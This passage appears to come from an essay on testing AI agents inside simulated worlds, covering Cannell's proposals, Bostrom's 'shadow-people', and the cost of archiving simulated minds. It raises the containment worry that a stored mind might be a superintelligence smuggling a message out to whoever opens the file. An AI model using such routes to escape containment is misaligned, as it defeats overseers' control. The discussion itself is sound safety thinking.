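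Cannell also suggests avoiding or faking pain. Any agent with goals will like some outcomes less than others, but he thinks human suffering goes beyond this. It can drive people to suicide, which an agent that only wanted more influence over its future would never choose. Makers could perhaps leave this kind of suffering out. They could also put one real agent among characters who only act as if they were hurt. The agent would still believe that its choices mattered, so the test might still work. Bostrom calls such characters "shadow-people" and points out that it may be impossible to behave exactly like a person without being conscious, and that simulating shadow-people may not take much less computation. Cannell's test, in which the losers choose the world they want to return to, also needs losers with real preferences.

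Preserving the inhabitants conflicts with keeping them isolated. The strict version of the pebble world deletes everything except a checked answer, because a stored orc might be a superintelligence with a message for whoever opens the file. The makers could instead lock the archive until they understood such minds well enough to revive them safely. Storing 20 billion orcs at $100 each per year would cost $2 trillion annually, or less if they were similar enough to compress. Makers who couldn't pay that would have to run a smaller world or delete people they had reason to think were conscious.
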